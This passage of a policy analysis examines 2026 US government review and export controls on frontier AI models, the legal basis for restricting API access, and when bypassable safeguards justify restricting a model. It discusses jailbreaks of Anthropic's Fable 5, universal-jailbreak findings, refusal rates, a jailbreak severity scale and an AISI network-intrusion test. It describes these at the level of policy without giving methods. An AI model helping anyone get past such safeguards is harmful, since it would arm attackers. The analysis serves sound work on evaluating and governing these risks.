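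The exemption spares open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI from review, though these are the Chinese companies whose releases, as Nolan notes, worry Washington most. A voluntary American scheme could hardly have made them submit their models. Even so, a review can delay a closed American model while a slightly less capable open Chinese model goes straight to customers.

People with different views on regulation criticized the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable AI rules, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies does not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally wants less regulation, saw a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". There is a reasonable case for classifying the tests, because a detailed account of how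 the NSA measures attack skill could help an attacker. Publishing a definition of "state of the art" seems much less likely to do so.

In early September, a coalition of groups from the left and right called for publication of the framework. On October 13, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

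### Britain loses early access, then recovers it

The UK's AI Security Institute had been getting leading American models before their release. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. Anthropic did not give the institute the latest version of Mythos and did not explain why, according to the Bloomberg article, which NDTV Profit carried as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

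The administration then reversed its decision, as the Telegraph reported on October 11 (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would get early access again. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III that had brought ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

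The order does not address what developers may share with allied governments. Companies apparently followed an instruction with no published basis, and a foreign government lost and regained access without seeing a rule in either case. This also mattered to customers, because for those few weeks the main independent government tester outside the United States may have been unable to check new models before their public release.

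### The White House Accord

By September the administration was also trying to influence what companies do internally. On September 29 Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. An order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

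Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and for break-ins to other systems, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees all of this work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

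On December 3, officials met the companies and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

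The auditors could be the most useful part of the Accord, since developers otherwise do much of their own safety testing. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor and no testing method. Two companies could therefore both meet the December deadline with audits of very different rigour. The commitments don't cover release dates or early access, so the Accord adds to the pre-release review without making it easier to predict.

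### Is the review voluntary in name only?

Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, made the best-known case that the order is in practice a licensing system. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, he called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and said that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. OpenAI had just hired Ball as its head of strategic futures, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, so he was not a neutral observer, though he stressed that the views in the essay were his own.

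The order's wording goes against his view, and other readers took it at face value. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the sharing of models as "purely voluntary" and notes that most major developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. It therefore expresses doubt that the order would change much in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray took a middle position in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calling the scheme voluntary in form but stressing how much lasting institutional structure it created.

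The government's response to a company that refuses is a better test than the wording. The only close example is from June 12, when Anthropic declined officials' request to take Fable 5 offline and received an export-control order the same day. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted terms that it openly disliked. The Center for American Progress treats OpenAI's decision as a result of what happened to Anthropic, and OpenAI plausibly had that in mind. But fear can't explain everything OpenAI did, because the company was briefing officials before the Fable 5 shutdown and had already considered a staggered launch.

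The government can also apply gentler pressure. Hayes and colleagues note that it is a large customer for many of these systems. When the White House opposed wider access to Mythos in the spring, Anthropic could in theory have ignored the objection, but it held back to avoid harming its relationship with the government, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic now has less freedom than its competitors because the settlement that ended the Fable 5 shutdown also covers its future releases, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* notes.

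The administration is right that no rule obliges a developer to submit a model, and Ball is right that a company with a leading closed model would take a serious risk by refusing. His word "licensing" is less accurate, because a licensing system normally has published criteria and a decision that the applicant can challenge. The White House maintains that it grants no permission, so it has no decision to justify and a developer has nothing to appeal. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan worry that this lets officials favour some companies over others without having to explain why.

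Ball's economic forecast has held up less well than his description. He warned that the approach would "break the AI industry within three to six months", because nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve the roughly 100 companies that officials approve (quoted in SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*). That would happen only if access stayed limited, and access to GPT-5.6 was limited for less than two weeks.

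### What a customer can find out about a release date

A business waiting for a new model can learn something about its release timing from the order and from the developer's announcements. Under the order, a covered model may spend up to 30 days with the government and then an unlimited time with selected partners. OpenAI promised general release of GPT-5.6 "in the coming weeks" and kept that promise, but it announced the exact date only two days ahead.

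A customer can't learn whether a model is covered, because the threshold is classified. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it doesn't list customers as recipients. Customers also don't know how the government and the developer choose trusted partners, so a firm can't tell whether it could qualify or whether a competitor already has. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that CAISI's ability to publish its findings was in doubt, so customers may not see the results afterwards either.

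A wait of a few weeks makes little difference to many firms, since their competitors are waiting too. Hayes and colleagues identify two exceptions. One is a firm whose competitor gets the model early as a trusted partner. The other is a firm that needs something specific in the new version, such as a fix for a security flaw, and remains exposed to the flaw while the finished fix is under review. They advise companies not to make commitments that depend on having a new model on the day it is released.

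The process took thirteen days for GPT-5.6. That is the best available guide to how long such a wait lasts, but it is a weak one, because OpenAI went through the process before the framework existed, with its own engineers in Washington and its chief executive talking directly to a cabinet secretary. A smaller developer might not get the same attention.

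## Did the US government have the legal power to restrict access?

The Commerce Department probably had the power to control exports of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 weights. Its claim to control who could use the models over the internet was much weaker, because since 2009 it had treated remote use of American computers as a service outside its export rules. No court decided the matter. Commerce withdrew its order after 18 days, and a customer dropped its lawsuit about a week later.

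### The two provisions in Lutnick's letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes the Commerce Department to control exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the June 12 order, identifies one provision of the act and one of the regulations as the order's legal basis.

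BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain foreign military-intelligence bodies. The rule covers those of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus a group of countries that includes Iran and North Korea.

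Lutnick's order went far beyond that list, covering every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking capabilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds. The government could answer that a narrower order would have been easy to evade, because a Russian intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere under any name. That is a reasonable security argument, but it fits poorly with a rule about "specific exports".

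Anthropic could have applied for a licence, but it could normally have expected a refusal, because BIS reviews applications under this section with a "presumption of denial".

Section 4817 of the act requires a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, according to the official text on GovInfo. The process must include a public comment period. Commerce can then control the technologies identified. The statute, which LegalFix reproduces, expressly allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

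Those words are the government's best textual support, because they show that Congress had letters like Lutnick's in mind. But they apply only to technology that has come through the identification process. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, confirmed in July that other departments had not reviewed the order, so it is doubtful that they had identified these two models beforehand. He was speaking only about the order, though, so an earlier finding about a broader category of AI might still satisfy the act.

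### How Commerce had used such letters before

Commerce has sent "is informed" letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). These private letters typically concern a particular customer that may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. Their requirements apply immediately, without the public comment that a new regulation normally involves. A broader, public restriction often follows.

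Shipping a machine to China is clearly an export, so those letters raised only the question of who should receive the goods. Lutnick's letter covered all foreign customers, most of whom received answers to questions rather than machines. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

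### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company exports an item by sending it out of the United States "in any manner". It also makes a deemed export when it releases "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the country. A foreign person is, broadly, someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so green-card holders fell outside the order. Commerce therefore had to show that a user abroad receives a controlled item, and that a foreign user in the United States receives technology or source code.

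Controls on model weights are the easiest for the government to justify legally. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls the weights the technology item itself, so emailing the file to another country would be an export in the ordinary sense. But API users never receive that file. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign staff, and Rozenshtein points out that it might shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

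BIS had put certain model weights on its control list in January 2025, through the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally remove it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control on weights was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, but Lutnick did not use it. His letter instead named the models, which Mayer Brown considers a new step because the 2025 rule covered only weights.

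The next possibility is that access to Fable 5 counted as a release of code. Source code is a program as people write it, and object code is the version a computer runs. Releasing controlled source code to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export, but the rule expressly excludes object code. Fable 5's users received neither. If giving a foreign colleague in Chicago a program's object code is not a deemed export, it is hard to see why letting that colleague send questions to the program would be.

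Sending object code abroad does count as an export, because object code is software. BIS (2023) clarified that passing on "access information", such as a password that unlocks protected software, also counts. An API key lets its owner get answers from the model but never a copy of it, so a government lawyer who compared the key to such a password would have a weak argument.

The department's own past advice hurts its case most on cloud access. In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) told a company that renting out computing capacity over the internet is a service outside the EAR, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. It added that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to people abroad who use a program on an American server without downloading it, and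 found "no export of software". Mayer Brown reports that industry has widely relied on these opinions and one from 2011, and that all three were still on the bureau's website in late June 2026.

The opinions do leave the government some power to restrict access. Each one answers a single company's question, based on the facts that company gave. Under the 2009 opinion, a provider may still need a licence if it knows that its service will help with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons, although Lutnick did not cite BIS's power to require one. As Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* summarises it, the 2011 opinion preserves controls on foreign workers' access to any controlled technology other than customers' own content. In 2014 BIS observed that "there may be export of technology" even when no software leaves the country.

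That last remark could matter a good deal for AI. A frontier model can give a customer new knowledge, such as how to break into a particular program, whereas a photo editor on a server returns the customer's own picture in a new form.

Rozenshtein develops this into a theory that the regulations could cover a single model output. They treat information necessary to develop or use a controlled item as "technology", and the controlled items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Working attack code written by a model might therefore qualify as technology, and the user would clearly have received it.

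The theory covers only dangerous answers, but the order also blocked uses that export no attack technology, such as drafting a letter to a patient. Rozenshtein concludes that Commerce would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The two sides disputed that point. Lutnick's letter did not make this argument. It placed the licence requirement on the models themselves, and Mayer Brown notes that it did not identify any controlled item that the models would help someone develop or use.

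### Distillation, and other arguments for the government

Commerce could also argue that giving someone access to a model eventually amounts to transferring it, because users can distill the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic had warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories were extracting its models' capabilities in this way, so it could hardly have dismissed the danger.

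Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* anticipates this argument and finds it weak. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a release must reveal the technology, which "theoretical or potential access" does not do. The essay also draws a parallel with object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with great effort, so the possibility of copying something that way is evidently not enough to make it a release.

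This reply is persuasive in the case of a lawyer who asks Fable 5 to check a brief, but less so in the case of a laboratory that sends millions of questions to copy the model. An order aimed at such customers would have been much easier to defend.

Export lawyers had noticed a more general problem with the cloud opinions long before Fable 5. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* observed that someone abroad who runs a program on an American server uses it exactly as if it were installed at home. A rule that depends on downloading can therefore look arbitrary, although in practice the host can still cut off a remote user.

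Anthropic had a possible defence in section 734.7 of the EAR, which exempts published software. Harvard Law Review calls this defence plausible for a widely available model. It is hard to reconcile with the claim that users receive no software, since a company can hardly publish something nobody receives. The exemption is more useful as a reply to the government, because if letting people use Fable 5 did release it, Anthropic had arguably released it to the general public before the order arrived. Mythos 5 would not qualify on either view, because only selected partners could use it.

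It is unclear whether other laws would have served Commerce better. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for most American sanctions, covers a wide range of dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But it bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and Harvard Law Review finds no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter in the Treasury's sanctions rules. Mayer Brown suggests a more conventional route under the EAR. BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control on them in a holding category for items not yet on its main list. This would have taken longer than sending a letter, but every developer would then know the threshold.

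Rozenshtein called the government's authority "facially plausible" on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter, calls its legal backing "novel and uncertain". The later judgment is the better guide because the letter relied on the broadest available theory, that using a model is itself an export. Narrower theories about weights or dangerous outputs had more support in the rules.

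### The challenges in court and in Congress

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. Part of its development team works from Canada, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, and lost access immediately. Legion argued that the order exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. It also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it described as integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a temporary block.

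The company called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Its developers had lost a tool they were using, and the company complained in its filing, quoted in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, that each further day sidelined its engineers. It is harder to believe that the harm was existential, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, Anthropic's older models still worked, and every competitor had lost Fable 5 too. ECRA was another obstacle, because it exempts Commerce's export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's judicial review provisions. The claim that the order went beyond ECRA itself was more promising.

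No judge ruled on whether the government had the legal power to restrict access. Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after Commerce rescinded the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7 in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had raised many of the same points on June 18, when they sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817, and what facts supported the finding about military intelligence. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard. Other questions were about who would decide on restoring access and whether Commerce would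 send such letters to more developers.

The members asked for answers by June 26. It is unclear whether Lutnick replied, though Kessler's testimony in July addressed some of the same questions.

Courts did rule on another use of executive power against Anthropic, the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and they reached opposite results under two different statutes. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one designation and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's directive that contractors stop doing business with the company. She found violations of the First and Fifth Amendments and the Administrative Procedure Act, and wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. On September 25 a divided panel of the federal appeals court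 in Washington upheld the other designation, which, Harris and Cho explain, lets the Pentagon keep removing Anthropic's products from its own systems. Neither ruling concerned export law, but they suggest that judges will examine a national-security claim when there is strong evidence of retaliation, and that the government can still win under a different statute. Legion had filed in Washington, where appeals go to the court that sided with the Pentagon.

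### A new rule for chips, and none for models

BIS has since claimed wider power over remote access, but only to computing hardware. Under a rule in force since November 19, 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies when someone uses that computing power to train or supply models for those companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

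This is a large departure from the 2009 opinion. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the statutory authority for all of it, especially because the bureau had supported a bill that would grant that authority, the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. Both WilmerHale and Mayer Brown treat the bill as a sign that existing law falls short. The bill doesn't prove this, since Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has.

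The rule does not settle whether answering a prompt counts as exporting a model. Its licence requirement applies to chips and servers, physical goods that BIS has long controlled. The rule also removed the unenforced control on model weights, so the regulations now contain less about models than they did in June.

Companies that relied on the old cloud opinions still have some reason to worry. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now considers renting such computing power to Chinese companies to have been illegal since 2023, although many in the industry had understood the rules to allow it. BIS could also retroactively reinterpret its opinions on remote software.

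### What a customer can rely on

Commerce removed the restriction by withdrawing the June 12 letter, which left the claimed power untested. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the licence requirement and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal. Commerce imposed and lifted the controls in letters to Anthropic, and the customers whose work stopped had no part in either decision.

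A lawsuit offers affected businesses little protection, mainly because a restriction that lasts a few weeks can disrupt their work and end before a judge considers it. Legion filed eleven days after the order, and the controls ended a week later. The developer is better placed to sue but also has stronger reasons to settle. Anthropic sued the Pentagon but negotiated with the Commerce Department, probably because talks could bring its models back sooner.

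Customers could also be liable if using a model counts as an export. In that case, Greenberg Traurig warns, a firm that builds a controlled model into its own software may make a deemed export whenever a foreign employee uses that software, even if the employee never logs in to the model directly. Mayer Brown says the order could be read broadly, so that this logic could extend to any AI product sold through the cloud, or narrowly, as addressing only these models' ability to produce attacks. Commerce withdrew the order without choosing between these readings, so a company with engineers in Toronto still cannot tell from the published rules whether their access to the next frontier model will need a licence.

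## When do safeguards that can be bypassed justify restricting a model?

Bypassable safeguards justify restricting a model when the bypass gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere and the developer cannot close the bypass before attackers use it. A bypass alone is not enough, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found one in every system it has tested. On the public evidence, the jailbreak that led to the shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 did not meet this standard, although officials had some reason to fear on the first day that it might.

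### The argument for restriction

The case for controls combines five claims:

- The model can do serious harm beyond what other available tools allow.
- Safeguards are what keep that ability from the public.
- People can bypass the safeguards.
- The harm would be hard to undo.
- Restricting the model prevents more harm than it causes.

A restriction is justified only if a single model meets all five conditions at the same time. For example, weak safeguards are harmless on a model that can do nothing new, and a dangerous model may be safe enough to sell if its safeguards are strong.

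Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* applies most of this argument to Fable 5. It argues that because Anthropic held back Mythos 5 as too dangerous for the public, an easily jailbroken Fable 5 could pose a risk that would lead governments to step in if it came from another technology. David Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is almost certainly serious. He added that Anthropic had itself lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

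Anthropic can't easily dismiss this argument because it starts from the company's own assessment of the danger. But it holds only if the jailbreak is easy and unlocks the dangerous capabilities rather than milder ones.

### What a model can do without safeguards

The best evidence that frontier models can do serious harm came six months after the shutdown. On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a test in which two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated company network. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

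The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive research. Its designers gave it many of the protections a careful firm would use and planted no weakness for the models to find. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without a login, and had to gain administrator control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for the newer model, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one.

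Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack on a well-run company:

- AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off.
- Protective software ran automatically, but no security team watched for the attack or responded to it.
- A Windows feature that helps protect stored passwords was off, because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The systems had only the security updates available before September 2026.
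- A setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.
- The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies now rely on.

AISI noted that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the models could improve the results, and it described its measurements as a minimum. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the result a significant step up. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

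The security company Irregular was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, because it consistently found and exploited serious flaws, but that it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI said before the release that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

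These results are weaker evidence about the models that officials restricted in June. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy on every attempt. Claude Mythos Preview had completed an easier AISI test in April, whose network contained a planted route to compromise. The claim that a frontier model can do exceptional harm was therefore plausible in June and much better supported by December.

Any such advantage is also temporary. AISI thinks comparable cyber skill may appear in open-weight models in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. After that, restricting a closed model would keep the skill from very few determined attackers. A restriction can delay attackers by perhaps a year, which is worthwhile if software makers use the time to fix their products.

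### How well safeguards hold

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 records universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested, but some systems were far harder to break than others. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart and found that an expert took 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one.

Developers learn from such tests. AISI and CAISI found a range of vulnerabilities in early versions of Anthropic's classifiers, and the company used the findings to strengthen them. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. According to SC Media, the company trained the new classifiers partly on attacks generated by its own automated testers.

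OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the model's own refusals, before any classifier or account monitoring. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. For Sol, the same calculation gives more than 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated suspicious requests may expose the attacker. OpenAI says that it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and monitors more of their activity.

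People can bypass the safeguards on every frontier model, so a regulator can't use that fact to decide which models to restrict. The useful facts are how much skill and time a bypass takes, who is likely to have both, and what they gain from it.

An attacker who bypasses a model's safeguards also faces other obstacles. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI pointed out that a real attacker would still have to get into the target's network and avoid or outrun its security team. Those obstacles protect a bank much better than a small firm with no security staff.

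### What a developer cannot take back

The developer of a closed model can block a jailbreak for everyone at once, but people who have already used it keep what they learned.

Knowledge of a software flaw can stay useful to attackers for years. Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of logging software, became public in December 2021. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated it, expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. If a jailbroken model revealed a new flaw of that kind, a bypass that worked for only a week could cause harm for years. A jailbreak that revealed only minor, publicly known flaws would not have this lasting effect, so whether the harm is irreversible depends on what the jailbreak reveals.

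### Testing the argument on the June case

Anthropic found that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could match Fable 5's results in Amazon's report. This suggests that the jailbreak didn't unlock the skills that made the underlying model dangerous. If so, an attacker could have got the same help by subscribing to another service, though this doesn't show that Fable 5 was harmless.

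Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has advised on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control agreement, read outside research on bypassing Fable 5 that Anthropic had given her. In that research, Fable 5 eventually produced scripts to test whether a fix for known flawed code worked. Moussouris called this the normal work of a defender, who has to find a bug, fix it and test the fix, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

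Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, told Axios that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole core of the Linux operating system and have it find every security bug, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. He said only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026).

Administration officials described a much more serious failure, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If they were right, nearly every part of the case for restriction would hold. But they offered no public evidence, and their account conflicts with what Moussouris and Stamos said.

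The officials' best defence is that on June 12 they had only hours to decide and could not know what else the method would unlock. GPT-5.5 answers the same question about a software flaw, but it lacks Mythos-level skills. Fable 5's answer, given despite its safeguards, may have been the first sign that people could reach much more dangerous abilities. If officials had waited for proof, an attacker might have used those abilities first.

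That reasoning could justify a pause of a few days while experts tested how much the method could bypass. It is a weaker reason for controls that lasted 18 days, and it doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Vetted partners were already using that model with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. Restricting Mythos 5 needed a separate justification, such as the suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to a Mythos model.

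CAISI could have settled some of this, but the public still has only Anthropic's paraphrase of its conclusion about the safeguards. In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked on June 30 for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls the same day, citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business. He did not explain how those risks had changed since June 12.

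### Grading a jailbreak

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the severity scale it had begun developing with its partners during the shutdown. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria, starting with capability gain, and adds up the scores. If the jailbreak gives attackers no capability beyond their existing tools, the assessor rates it CJS-0 regardless of the other three criteria.

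Two invented cases show how the scale works. In one, a tester gets a model to write working attack code for a single type of website flaw. The code saves a beginner some time, but an expert would learn nothing from it. The tester needs many attempts and reports the method privately to the developer. In the other, someone on a public forum posts a prompt that works on the first try and gets the model to give expert help with every stage of an attack.

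| Criterion | What it measures | Narrow jailbreak | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Low | Highest |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task it works on | Low | Highest |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort turns it into an attack | Low | Highest |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of it | None | Highest |
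| Likely level | | CJS-1 | CJS-4 |

The universal case closely resembles one of Anthropic's own examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic rates this example CJS-4. The narrow case is harder to rate because the result depends on which tools the assessor thinks of comparing it with. If a free tool already writes the same attack code equally well, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0.

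That comparison also changes over time. Anthropic's draft gives the example of a model jailbroken to find Log4Shell. This would have been a severe jailbreak in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every security scanner detects it. Scoring this way is sensible for a single jailbreak, but when several developers improve together, each new model makes jailbreaks of its competitors look less serious, even though attackers as a group can now do more.

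Scoring discoverability also takes judgement, because an assessor has to guess whether someone else will soon find a technique that is still secret. Assessors can also raise the level given by the total score, but not lower it, if they think the total understates the danger. They might do so for a narrow jailbreak that had exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or for one that the developer could not fix soon. Two careful assessors could therefore differ by a level or more.

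Amazon's jailbreak would score CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence, which indicates that it gave attackers no added capability, but near the top of the scale on the officials' account. If the scale had existed in June, it would at least have focused the argument on whether other models could do the same things, which can be tested.

The scale has weaknesses as a tool for governments. Its most important criterion is also the basis of Anthropic's defence in June, and some of the partners helping Anthropic draft the scale develop or sell AI models. The draft doesn't name an independent assessor or specify the level at which a government should intervene. Anthropic has said only what it will do itself. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, it will start introducing countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

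### If every bypass counted

Anthropic warned in June that the government's approach, applied across the industry, could "halt all new model deployments", as quoted in PixelMind AI's *Disarming the Defenders*. Anthropic's reasoning holds if officials treat any narrow jailbreak as grounds for restriction, since every model has narrow jailbreaks.

It is not clear that anyone wanted to go that far. Sacks said the administration would like to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed this jailbreak. Under that approach, companies could release models but would have to withdraw them whenever somebody found a new bypass. Anthropic expects people to find many minor ones, so a business that depended on the model would hardly be better off.

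The government did not follow either approach afterwards. Fable 5 returned on July 1, although Anthropic still thought it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks and opened a programme for researchers to report new ones. GPT-5.6 went on general release on July 9. The worst fears about the precedent have therefore not come true, but officials have never explained what standard they apply. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June 2 executive order, S&P Global reported. His remark may give developers a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't specify how secure a model has to be.

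Punishing every breach of a safeguard would also create a bad incentive, because developers could protect themselves by promising to block less. Anthropic deliberately makes Fable 5 block many requests that are probably harmless, and it says the Amazon jailbreak got past only this outer layer. Models such as GPT-5.5 could do the same work without a bypass, so there was no jailbreak of those models to report.

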